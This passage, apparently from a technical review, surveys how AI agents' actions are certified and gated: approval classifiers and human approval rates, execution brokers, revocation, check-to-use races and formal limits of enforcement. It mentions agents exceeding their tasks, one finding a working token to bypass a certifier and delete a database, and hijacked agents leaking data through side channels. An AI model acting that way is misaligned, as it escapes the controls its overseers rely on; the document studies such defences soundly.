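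Rates like these depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent experiment with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8 per cent of the acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside a project without a check. Among the types of action the classifier does check, it still missed 70.3 per cent of those that went too far.

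A classifier that reads only the command also can't determine what the command will do. A routine command to rebuild a program may delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead runs each command in a sandbox with no network access, gives a language model a report of the effects, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects them. When the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8 per cent of tasks ended in damage, compared with at least 35.3 per cent under six existing systems, and the system blocked only 1.0 per cent of the harmless versions. The method suits files, which the system can restore, but a company can't use it to test a bank transfer.

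### What people approve

Human approval may be less safe than it looks, because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

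Adding the testers' review to auto mode would hardly have helped. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 per cent overall. Anthropic sells auto mode, which came out ahead, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

A study by other researchers also found that people often approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40.3 per cent of the actions that exceeded its task. Participants who had first written their own permission rules approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions that still reached them, although the two groups saw different mixes of actions.

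People approve actions without judging them properly, partly from fatigue and partly because the prompts give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had switched off the prompts or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products are a raw command on one line. People do reject proposals when they have more to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, though many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

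An approver should therefore see what an action will change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from a mistake, and warns against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that shows a request with the earlier actions it builds on and their combined effect. For the fifth invoice in the earlier example, it would show that the payment brings the supplier's total to 24,000 euros. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers, assigning them work that fits their expertise, and excluding anyone who benefits from the output. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a human signature covers one exact proposal and its evidence, so it can't be reused for another proposal, but it doesn't ensure that the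 signer read the proposal.

### Earning the right to stop asking

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes reserving human attention for whatever nobody has checked in advance. The paper concerns "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. Because a signature shows only who endorsed a skill, each one also carries one of four verification levels:

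| Level | What somebody has done | When the system consults a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and vouched for its list of permitted actions | Only for irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests designed to make it misbehave | As above, and the system ends the session if the log and the actual effects differ |
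| Formal | Software has checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

Metere considers the last level an aspiration for now. The operator sets the level before the agent starts, and the agent can neither raise it nor edit the skill unnoticed. A skill passes the tests only if every effect has an approved entry in the log and every entry marked as carried out has a matching effect.

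This would reduce the number of prompts, and going by Anthropic's figures, people seem to judge better when they have seen fewer of them. But even early in a session, the testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so the remaining prompts would also have to be more informative. A verification level, like the certificates for whole agents described earlier, can't settle an individual case, such as whether the company owes the money on a particular invoice.

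### Does a judgement deserve the name?

Researchers disagree about whether approval by a model or a person should count as a certificate. The strict view, that it should not, follows from the definition of a sound certifier, which never certifies anything the policy forbids. Liu Yanglet and colleagues make soundness an axiom. Bhattarai and Vu, whose Command Gate appeared in the previous section, exclude language models from the decision altogether. A fixed rule also gives the same answer however often an agent repeats a request. If a model has an independent 5 per cent chance of approving a bad request each time, an agent that tries 14 times is more likely than not to get it approved.

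Those who accept fallible judgement reply that exact rules leave the hardest questions unanswered. The rule engine in He and Yu's test approved 34.7 per cent of the unsafe changes because it could not take their context into account. Trębacz and colleagues accept less determinism in exchange for a system that can weigh a user's intent, and do not expect it ever to give firm guarantees. They think the decision is easier to evaluate and monitor when a separate model makes it. Designers can also limit repeated attempts, as in Claude Code, which stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

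Part of the dispute is about what the certificate certifies. Liu Yanglet and colleagues themselves allow a human reviewer to act as certifier, although people make mistakes. The certificate can be sound if the policy is "the backup specialist and two other validators must approve", because a program can check the signatures. But if the policy is "the deletion must not destroy the last backup", the same signatures are only evidence, and the certificate can be wrong. Calling both "certified" hides this difference from whoever relies on the result. A certificate that includes a judgement should therefore state who made it and how often they have been wrong in tests. The judgement should also add to the exact rules, not replace them, so that a model or a person can stop a payment the rules allow but cannot approve one they forbid.

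## How is an action without a valid certificate kept from running?

An agent that finds a working token, as the one at PocketOS did, can bypass the certifier. A certificate therefore restrains an agent only if the target system refuses every request that doesn't come through the executor. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an executor of this kind for changes to cloud systems. The executor acts on certificates from He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary and works as a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

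### Taking away the agent's credentials

In He and Yu's design, the agent's account has no right to change live systems. The agent can read their state and submit proposals. Only the broker can obtain credentials for making changes, and it does so only after checking a certificate.

The provider must enforce this division. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, an organisation-wide rule denies risky operations unless the request comes from the broker or from a temporary session that the broker opened. On Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, the agent's account has no permission to create, change or delete protected objects. A further check rejects any change to these objects that lacks the broker's labels.

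Providers' permission systems can't express every limit. AWS can restrict a session to adding rules to one particular firewall, but it may not be able to restrict the session to one port. In that case the request has to go through the broker's proxy, a program that reads the whole request and compares it with the certificate before passing it on.

He and Yu also assume that the agent has no other working credentials. Human operators have emergency accounts for events such as network outages, and the company has to prevent the agent from accessing those accounts.

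### One firewall change

In He and Yu's example, an agent proposes opening port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to a range of internal addresses so that a new service can run. The certifier finds that this complies with the company's firewall policy and signs a certificate. The certificate contains the exact operation, target and parameters, the state of the system at the time, a validity period, the policy version, a revocation number and a nonce (a number that works only once).

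When the agent asks for the change, the broker makes eight checks:

| Check | When the firewall change fails it |
|---|---|
| Signature | The certifier did not sign this certificate, or somebody has altered it |
| Match | The agent asks for a different port, firewall or address range |
| Time | The validity period has ended |
| Policy version | The company has changed its policy since certification |
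| Revocation | The company has cancelled the certificate |
| Drift | The relevant part of the network has changed too much |
| Reuse | The broker has already reserved this certificate's nonce |
| Enforceability | Neither AWS nor the proxy can hold the session to the certified limits |

Suppose an engineer shuts down the subnet, the section of the network that the rule concerns, after the certifier has signed. The signature is still genuine and the request still matches, but the broker queries the live network, finds the subnet gone, and refuses to obtain a credential. It signs a record of the failed check and the reason. The agent has to submit a new proposal, which the certifier evaluates against the current network.

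If all eight checks succeed, the broker obtains a temporary credential that can only add incoming rules to this one firewall. The proxy confirms the port and addresses and uses the credential to send the request, so the agent never needs to hold the credential. The broker signs a record of the outcome.

The drift check compares the state in the certificate with the current state:

distance(relevant state at certification, relevant state now) ≤ ε

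The policy sets the tolerance ε for each type of action. When ε is zero, the broker rejects a request if the resource has changed at all. In a simulation where other processes were working on the same systems, the broker rejected 4.2 per cent of requests at this setting. Some of these rejections were probably unnecessary, because the simulated changes included edits to descriptions and tags.

### Repeated requests and crashes

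The broker reserves the nonce before it obtains a credential. It inserts the certificate's identifier and nonce into a database table that accepts each pair only once. If two copies of a request arrive together, only one insertion succeeds. If the broker looked up the nonce and stored it in separate steps, both copies could pass the lookup before the broker stored the nonce.

This order makes crashes harder to handle. If the broker crashes after reserving the nonce, it may have no record of whether the change went through. Repeating the request might make the change twice, and skipping it might leave the change undone. The broker therefore attaches an identifier, computed from the certificate's number and nonce, to each request it sends to the provider. After a restart, it can use the identifier to check with the provider whether the request ran.

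Some providers can't confirm whether an action ran. The broker then treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for a new one. Applying again is safe for a firewall change, because the certifier can see whether the port is open. With a payment, the certifier must not approve the same invoice again until somebody has found out whether the bank made the first transfer.

### Withdrawing permission

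Each certificate contains the value of a central counter at the time of signing, and the broker rejects any certificate with a value lower than the current one. The company cancels certificates by raising the counter. The broker therefore needs no list of cancelled certificates, but each increase cancels every outstanding certificate, including the harmless ones.

Each copy of the broker stores the counter's value locally and refreshes it every 5 seconds. In tests, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start rejecting all requests with revoked certificates. The prototype could handle up to 820 Kubernetes changes a second, so about 4,260 changes could go through in 5.2 seconds if that many revoked certificates were waiting. If the broker loses contact with the revocation service, its stored value expires after 5 seconds. It then rejects all requests until the connection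 returns, which blocks revoked certificates but also stops every other change the agents try to make.

Raising the counter also doesn't cancel a credential the broker has already obtained, because the broker checks the counter only before obtaining one. Kubernetes credentials last 60 seconds and AWS credentials 900 seconds, the shortest period AWS supports. A thief could therefore have up to 15 minutes to use a stolen AWS credential, though only within the limits that AWS and the proxy enforce.

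Revoking credentials may also not stop work that another system has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that has put a job in a queue and reserved a resource with a provider. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end, but a remote worker can still take the job from the queue and complete it.

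Zhu and Wang put a "fence" at each point where an effect can occur. The fence rejects any action that depends on a withdrawn permission, however late it arrives. Work that also has valid permission from another source can continue only after the system explicitly switches it to that source. The system reports that the old permission has no remaining effect only when it has accounted for every registered queue and provider, and it never treats a timeout as success. In simulated tests, a late action got through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew the permission without a fence. Fences blocked it in two other runs. The method can't cover a provider that offers no fence, no expiry date and no reliable way to find out what happened to a job.

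### How the broker performed

He and Yu wrote the broker in about 4,200 lines of code and ran three copies of it on AWS with a shared database. For each arrangement, they did 100 warm-up runs and then 5,000 measured runs, sending one request at a time. The table gives typical times in milliseconds.

| Step | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signature, format and match | 0.25 | 0.28 |
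| Reserve the nonce | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Query the live state for drift | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Obtain a temporary credential | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Write the record | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| **Total added by the broker** | **28.20** | **136.90** |
| The change itself | 12.50 | 85.00 |

With the broker, a Kubernetes change took about 41 milliseconds and an AWS change about 222, not counting the time to obtain a certificate. In the slowest 1 per cent of runs, the broker added more than 47 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 284 on AWS. A simpler proxy that only applied fixed rules added 8.5 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 8.2 on AWS. Nearly all the broker's delay comes from fetching the current state and a credential from the provider. Without the drift check, the added time falls to 16.1 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 51.6 on AWS.

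The paper's figures for AWS are inconsistent. Its table lists 46.7 milliseconds for obtaining a credential, but one passage gives 105.2. Using 105.2 in the table would bring the total added delay to 195.4 milliseconds, which matches the 195 given in the conclusion. The two larger figures, 105.2 and 195, may come from an earlier set of measurements.

When handling many requests at once, the broker reached 820 changes a second on Kubernetes and 240 on AWS, where the limit was how fast AWS would issue credentials. He and Yu consider the broker suitable for infrequent, high-risk changes such as firewall rules, but not for control systems that have to react within microseconds.

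They also sent the broker nine types of bad request, with 1,000 cases of each. The requests had no certificate, a malformed one or an outdated one, asked for something other than the certified change, reused a nonce, or arrived after the subnet had changed or while the revocation service was unreachable. The broker rejected them all, but when the revocation service was unreachable, it did so only after its stored counter value had expired. In 25 simulated crashes before the broker contacted the provider, no change occurred. In another 25 during or just after contact, the broker determined the correct outcome each time and never made a change twice.

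These tests show that the checks work as programmed, since each type of bad request was one that a particular check was designed to catch. He and Yu simulated the network failures and crashes in a test program, not on the live cloud. None of the nine types of request went straight to AWS or Kubernetes, so the tests don't show whether either would have refused a request that bypassed the broker. A company would have to test that on its own systems, which are likely to contain forgotten credentials.

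### Why checking first leaves a gap

Suppose a company runs two copies of the invoice agent from earlier sections. A supplier has received 13,200 euros today, and at the same moment each copy proposes paying it another 4,800. The certifier adds each payment to the current total, gets 18,000, and approves both because the daily limit is 20,000. Each certificate was correct when the certifier issued it, but the two payments bring the supplier's total to 22,800.

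Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that a system which checks an action and carries it out in two separate steps can't rule this out. Let Adm(s, a) mean that action *a* is permissible in state *s*. The failure takes three steps:

1. The gate checks *a* in state *s*, where Adm(s, a) is true, and records "allow".
2. Somebody else changes the state from *s* to *s\**, where Adm(s\*, a) is false.
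3. The gate carries out *a* in state *s\**, relying on the recorded answer.

The proof assumes that outside changes can make a permitted action impermissible, that the gate can't prevent, delay or foresee them, and that they can occur at any point between the check and the action. Under these assumptions, the sequence above is always possible.

An atomic system runs the check and the action as a single step that nothing can interrupt. If the outside change comes before this step, the check runs in *s\** and the gate blocks the action. If the change comes afterwards, the action has already happened in a state that permitted it.

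A lock or database transaction closes the gap between the check and the action if it covers both, because it turns them into one step. Repeating the check just before the action only shortens the gap. Reading the latest values from a shared database doesn't close it, since they can change after the gate has read them. Better rules don't close it either, because the gate's decision is already correct for *s*.

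The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and programmers have long known the problem as "time of check to time of use". Fernandez extends it to escalation. If an employee approves an escalated payment on Friday and it goes out on Monday, the supplier's total may have changed over the weekend. The system therefore has to check the rules again in the same step as the payment.

Fernandez classes AWS's permission system and several common policy engines as "split", meaning they check and act separately. Kubernetes' admission checks are partly atomic, because they cover the object a request changes but not quotas shared with other objects. The paper's example of a fully atomic system is Fernandez's own Agent Control Protocol.

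The company with two invoice agents can solve its problem without the bank's help. It keeps each supplier's total in its own database and adds a new payment in a single operation that succeeds only if

total + 4,800 ≤ 20,000

One agent raises the total to 18,000, and the other's attempt fails. The executor sends the approved payment only after the total has been raised. The bank may take hours to complete it, but the limit still holds because every payment needs a reserved amount. If a transfer fails, somebody has to release the reservation. This method doesn't help with facts outside the company's control, such as whether the supplier has just closed its account.

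### How much a last-moment check helps

By Fernandez's definition, drift checks and revocation only shorten the interval between certification and execution, although He and Yu write that these measures close it. An interval remains because the broker reads the live state, obtains a credential and then sends the change. Based on the typical times in the table, an AWS firewall could still change in the 50 to 130 milliseconds between the broker reading its state and the certified change taking effect.

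For accidental changes, a gap this short hardly matters. If relevant changes occur at random at an average rate λ, the probability of at least one during a gap of length *w* is

1 − e^(−λw)

With one relevant change an hour, a ten-minute-old certificate has a 15 per cent chance of being out of date. With a gap of 130 milliseconds, the chance is about 1 in 28,000.

The calculation fails when changes cluster or someone times them deliberately. Two agents working through the same invoices are likely to act close together, and an attacker can wait for the right moment. The broker's reading may also be out of date, since cloud providers take time to spread a change through their systems, as He and Yu acknowledge. A last-moment check therefore protects well against ordinary drift, but spending limits and other shared quotas need an atomic step.

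Other designs leave much shorter or longer gaps between reading the state and acting. The gate in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) reads the state after every tool call and starts the next call microseconds later. An agent may need seconds to prepare a request, but the gate can check the proof while other work continues. The gate's guarantee assumes that each call starts from the state the gate last read.

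The gap between check and action is much larger for agents that use a web browser. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a model may spend seconds interpreting a page while the page's own scripts keep changing it. Checking for relevant changes immediately before the click reduces the risk but can't remove it, because the web offers no way to combine a check and a click in one step.

### Decision, grant and redemption

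EBL-Core, the specification in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, requires the recheck and the action to happen in one atomic step, and explicitly rules out designs that allow other changes between them. One way to comply is a conditional write. The request includes the version number of the record the certifier examined, and the target system makes the change only if that version is still current.

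EBL-Core also separates the approval of an action from the power to perform it. The certifier produces a decision and the reasoning behind it. A "release contract" then records the decision, the exact action, the evidence, the policy versions and the period of validity. If the decision is positive, an issuer can create a grant, which is permission to perform that action once. Using the grant is called redemption. An auditor can hold and check a release contract without having the power to move money.

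A grant starts as "issued" and can change only once, to "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". It can be redeemed only if the action, evidence, context and policy versions are the same as when the decision was made, and all the evidence is still valid. A new policy version therefore blocks an existing grant even if the new rules do not affect the action.

If 32 programs simultaneously try to redeem the grant for the 7,500 USDC transfer described earlier, the first attempt to reach the store of grants changes the grant from "issued" to "consumed" and makes the transfer in the same step. The other 31 fail. If a revocation reaches the store first, all 32 fail. A nonce alone wouldn't ensure this, because two executors without a shared record could each accept it.

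*From Intent to Execution Grant* reports 100 trials of this test, with 3,200 attempts in all. Each trial had exactly one successful attempt and one transfer. In another 100 trials, a revocation competed with a redemption, and no transfer followed a revocation. The software also gave the expected result for 34 sample decisions and in 15 checks of how contracts and grants behave when something changes.

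The grants and the simulated transfers were in one program's memory, so a single lock could cover both. A real transfer happens on a bank's computers, which the company's lock cannot cover. Whoever deploys EBL-Core has to find a mechanism for real transfers, which may be impossible if the bank offers no conditional transfers. The Sovereign Execution Broker meets part of the requirement. Its shared database prevents two copies of the broker from using the same certificate, but its drift check and the change itself are separate steps.

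### When the action departs from the certificate

An executor can start from a valid certificate and still do something the certificate doesn't cover. A tool may run a different call from the certified one or return an unexpected result. Liu Yanglet and colleagues therefore set a rule they call "no conformance, no completion", which requires the realized trace to conform to the certified one. If it doesn't, the executor must halt, undo the work or escalate before any irreversible action.

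They don't say how to test for conformance, but they state what a test must guarantee. With L for the set of permitted traces,

if τ_proposed ∈ L and Conform(τ_realized, τ_proposed) = 1, then τ_realized ∈ L

If the certifier is also sound and the executor acts only on certified traces, every completed trace is permissible.

Conform is hard to define. The two traces can't be required to be identical, because nobody knows the transaction number or exact time of a payment in advance. But a tolerance can let a violation through. Suppose the certifier approves a dollar invoice worth 4,950 euros and allows 2 per cent for movements in the exchange rate. The payment could then cost 5,049 euros, over the limit of 5,000. The certifier has to check the highest amount the tolerance allows, so the tolerance here can be only about 1 per cent.

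In a long job, the executor can compare the two traces after each step. If a lookup returns a different account number from the one in the certified trace, the executor can stop before the payment. With a single bank transfer, a comparison can only reveal a mistake after the transfer is made, so the executor has to send exactly the certified request. The broker's proxy is meant to ensure this. The broker also records the result and, where available, a fingerprint of the system's state after the change, so that reviewers can look for departures later.

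A call can match its certificate exactly and still give the agent more power than anyone intended. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated computer with read-only access. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

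In Zhu and Wang's design, a broker withholds whatever the provider returns from the agent. The broker works out from the provider's records what the new resource can do, and a separate decision determines whether the agent may use it. The agent then receives only a reference to the resource. Each protected use needs a single-use permit, which the broker checks again when the use takes effect. After a refund, the agent gets its money back, but it does not regain its allowance for another resource if the credential still works.

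In the researchers' own test cases, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases, the system controlled real software containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The method depends on authentic records from the provider. If the records are missing or ambiguous, the resource stays locked.

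## What does the safety guarantee cover, and what falls outside it?

Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove two theorems about what a company is guaranteed when it puts a certifier and an executor between an agent and the company's bank account. Both proofs are only a few lines long because the hard part is one of the assumptions.

### Four axioms and two theorems

The theorems rest on four axioms. In the table, L is the set of traces the policy permits, C is the set the certifier certifies, and Σ\* is the set of all possible traces.

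| Axiom | Formally | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Policy boundary | L ⊆ Σ\* | The policy divides all traces into permitted and forbidden ones |
| Sound certification | C ⊆ L | The certifier never certifies a forbidden trace |
| Execution authorisation | Execute(τ) → τ ∈ C | The executor acts only on certified traces |
| Conformance | If τ_proposed ∈ L and τ_realized conforms to it, then τ_realized ∈ L | The executor either stays close enough to the certified trace to remain within the policy, or it stops, undoes the work or escalates before any irreversible step |

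The first theorem concerns what the executor accepts:

Execute(τ) → τ ∈ C → τ ∈ L

Execution authorisation means that the executor acts only on certified proposals, and soundness means that the policy permits every certified proposal. Together they give the first theorem, that the executor acts only on proposals the policy permits. The second theorem uses the conformance axiom to extend this result from the proposal to the realized trace, so every trace the executor completes is also permissible.

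The guarantee depends mainly on the certifier being sound, which the theorems don't help to establish. Soundness is trivial if the certifier rejects everything or the policy permits everything. For a useful certifier and a serious policy, somebody has to show that C lies inside L. With the limit of 5,000 euros per payment, a programmer can do this by reading the few lines of code that compare the numbers. With a rule such as "the deletion must not destroy the last backup", the certifier depends on the judgement of models or people, and nobody can prove that they never make mistakes.

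Investigators can still use the theorems to narrow down what went wrong. If the executor made a forbidden payment, at least one axiom was false. Either the certifier approved a payment it should have stopped, the executor acted without a certificate, or the payment differed from the certified one.

### Counting a certifier's mistakes

Liu Yanglet and colleagues also provide measures for certifiers that are not perfectly sound. Each measure is a share of all the proposals that a particular agent makes:

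- Gap is the share that the policy forbids.
- u is the share that the policy forbids but the certifier certifies anyway (unsafe certification).
- m is the share that the policy permits but the certifier does not certify (missed certification).
- y is the share that the certifier certifies (executable yield).

A simple equation connects them. The policy permits a share 1 − Gap of the proposals, and the certifier misses m of these, so the permitted and certified share is 1 − Gap − m. Adding the forbidden proposals that the certifier lets through gives

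y = 1 − Gap − m + u

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which the policy forbids 100. The certifier wrongly certifies 5 of the forbidden ones and misses 150 of the 900 permitted ones. It therefore certifies 750 permitted proposals and 5 forbidden ones, and the yield is

1 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.005 = 0.755

or 75.5 per cent. The risk that an executed trace is forbidden is u/y, which is 5/755 or about 0.66 per cent. The certifier's recall, the share of permitted proposals that it certifies, is 750/900 or 83.3 per cent.

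Now suppose the same certifier checks a worse agent, half of whose proposals are forbidden. The certifier still passes 5 per cent of forbidden proposals and 83.3 per cent of permitted ones.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Better agent | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden proposals | 100 | 500 |
| Forbidden and certified | 5 | 25 |
| Permitted and certified | 750 | about 417 |
| Yield | 75.5% | 44.2% |
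| Risk per executed trace | 0.66% | 5.7% |

The risk is more than eight times as high, although nothing about the certifier has changed. If g is the share of forbidden proposals, *a* the share of those that the certifier passes, and *r* its recall, the risk is

ag / (ag + r(1 − g))

When nine in ten proposals are forbidden, it reaches 35 per cent. A fallible certifier's safety therefore depends on the agent it guards, and a supplier who tests a certifier with a well-behaved agent will report a risk that is too low for a hijacked one. The formula is also optimistic for a hijacked agent because it keeps *a* constant, while an attacker who discovers which forbidden proposals get through can keep submitting them. Only a sound certifier, for which *a* is zero, gives the same protection whatever the agent does.

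Yield can mislead too, because unsafe certifications increase it. If the certifier in the first example certified all 100 forbidden proposals, its yield would rise from 75.5 to 85 per cent. The size of the gap also depends on the policy. Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove that adding a rule cannot reduce the gap, provided the rule creates no exceptions to existing ones. An agent's figures may therefore get worse when a company tightens its rules, even if the agent hasn't changed.

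### What the theorems leave out

*From Intent to Execution Grant* acknowledges that a gate following its specification can't by itself ensure that a request reflects what the user wanted, that the evidence is true, that every action passes through the gate, that the executor performs the action faithfully, or that the outcome is correct. Liu Yanglet and colleagues assume faithful execution as an axiom, but their theorems do not establish the other four.

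The most serious gap is an action that never reaches the gate. In the theorems, "execute" refers only to what the executor does, so an agent that finds a working token, as the one at PocketOS did, can delete a database while all four axioms remain true. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying agents' actions, makes such assumptions visible by including separate error terms in its safety bound for an incomplete record of actions, faulty deployment and clock errors. The paper also shows that the record will be complete if the component that carries out actions is the only one with credentials.

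A company may also overlook a route by which an agent can act. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the system can send a message, and some of these may be obscure. An agent without an email tool might still put a customer's details in the title of a calendar invitation or in the address of a web page it requests.

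Agents can also do harm through text alone. Bhattarai and Vu note that their gate does not stop a model from suggesting unsafe actions. The invoice agent could tell an employee that a supplier has confirmed its new account, and the employee might then pay a fraudster by hand. The company could require a certificate for every message to staff, but the certifier would have to judge whether free text is misleading, which no exact rule can do.

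A gate also cannot make an agent act. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a way to reach the "formal" level of verification, which the earlier paper on skills had left as an aspiration. The method treats the language model as an adversary that may attempt any tool call. One program works out the most that a skill's scripts could do, a second check rejects any call outside the declared list, and a third searches short sequences of calls for violations. With ten declared abilities and up to eight calls, the search covers about 214 million sequences. The three checks are meant to cover everything in the threat model except the model's freedom to refuse to act, which Metere leaves to a comparison of the log with the actual effects at the end of each session. That comparison would not catch an invoice agent that never proposes paying the electricity bill,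 because the log and the effects would still agree and the agent would have broken no rule.

The policy itself may be wrong. The theorems define "permissible" as whatever the policy permits, so a policy that allows fraudulent payments makes those payments permissible. Liu Yanglet and colleagues acknowledge that certificates don't settle disagreements about values or prevent someone from capturing the policy for their own ends. To catch mistakes, Schneider advises deriving consequences from the formal rules, trying them on specific scenarios and comparing the results with what people meant.

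Evidence can be false even when its signature is genuine. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier sends a letter with a new account number and a new telephone number. An employee calls that number, is told that the details are correct, and signs an approval. The company then pays the fraudster. If the policy requires only an employee's approval, the certifier has made no mistake and both theorems hold. If the policy requires that the account belong to the supplier, the certifier is unsound because it certified a forbidden payment.

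The axioms don't cover how the components resist attack. Anyone with the certifier's signing key can issue a certificate for any payment, and anyone who can change the executor can remove its check. Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor's rules or memory, and the supplier file needs the same protection.

Even when every component is intact, the certifier can't account for later events. *AI Harness* points out that a gate can use the proposal and recorded data but not a disturbance that comes afterwards. For example, a supplier may go bankrupt an hour after a fully certified payment.

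### Which policies a gate can enforce

Some policies are beyond any gate of a given type, however well somebody builds it. Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break the policy. A policy must meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it:

1. The policy judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. Once a partial run breaks the policy, nothing that follows can repair it.
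3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they all have the form "nothing bad happens". The daily limit for each supplier is a safety property. Ray's rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment fails the third condition, so it is not one.

The second condition affects ordinary bookkeeping. Suppose a company's books must always balance, and an agent tries to move 1,000 euros between two accounts by recording a withdrawal and then a deposit. The books don't balance after the withdrawal, and the agent could crash at that point, so the gate has to block the withdrawal even though the deposit would balance the books again. The company must therefore combine the two entries into a single action.

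A policy can meet the three conditions and still be unenforceable. "No supplier waits more than 30 days for payment" is a safety property, because a violation is visible on day 31, but the gate can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider gives a similar example with a limit in seconds, and points out that a limit in execution steps would be enforceable, since a monitor can stop a program before it takes another step. Basin, Jugé and colleagues build this difference into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

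A gate with more powers can enforce more policies. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can suppress an action without stopping the program, or insert actions of their own. An executor that can insert actions could pay an overdue invoice on day 29 if the agent had done nothing. But the company would need to decide in advance which payments the executor may initiate without a proposal.

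### When the proposal is a program

A certifier can check a fixed list of tool calls, with every value filled in, by applying simple rules to each call. If the agent instead proposes to run a program it has written, the certifier has to predict what the program will do on any input.

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "this agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of such a property. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) adds that the theorem applies only if agents can write programs in a general-purpose language. It does not apply to an agent that can only fill in the fields of a payment form.

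No certifier can always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Suppose a program runs a computation *q* and then deletes the database. The program is safe exactly when *q* never finishes, so a certifier that always judged such programs correctly could determine, for every *q*, whether it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider use the same connection to work out which policies can be enforced by checking a program before it runs. A check that must always finish can enforce exactly those policies for which some procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program complies. "The program ends within 100 steps" is such a policy, but "the program eventually ends" is not.

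Asking the agent for a proof doesn't remove the limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that accepts any finite evidence a machine can check. One program in the paper goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, is that no such number exists. The program does nothing forbidden in tests of up to a million steps, but a certificate of its safety would have to prove the conjecture.

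The table shows which answers such evidence can provide for every program.

| Requirement | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but some checks take about T steps |

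Adding rules helps, but no sound set of rules covers every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set *n* bits long leaves out some safe program of about the same length. The proof uses a program that queries the gatekeeper about its own behavior and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a certifier could examine every state a program might reach. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows why this is little comfort. If an agent's context has L entries, each with B + 1 possible values, a verifier that can observe the agent only from outside may have to follow it for at least

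(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

rounds. With 20 entries and 10 possible values for each, this is about 10²⁰ rounds, which would take around three million years at a million rounds a second. A language model's context is far larger.

These are worst cases. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. An attacker in control of an agent could write such programs, but a certifier stays sound by refusing any program it can't verify, which means it also refuses some safe ones.

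A monitor can also avoid the prediction. Hamlen and colleagues explain that it can enforce a rule against a forbidden action by waiting until the program is about to perform it. For an agent, this means running the program without credentials and requiring a certificate for each outside effect. The certifier then judges one payment at a time and doesn't need to know whether the program will finish. But the program may stop halfway through a task.

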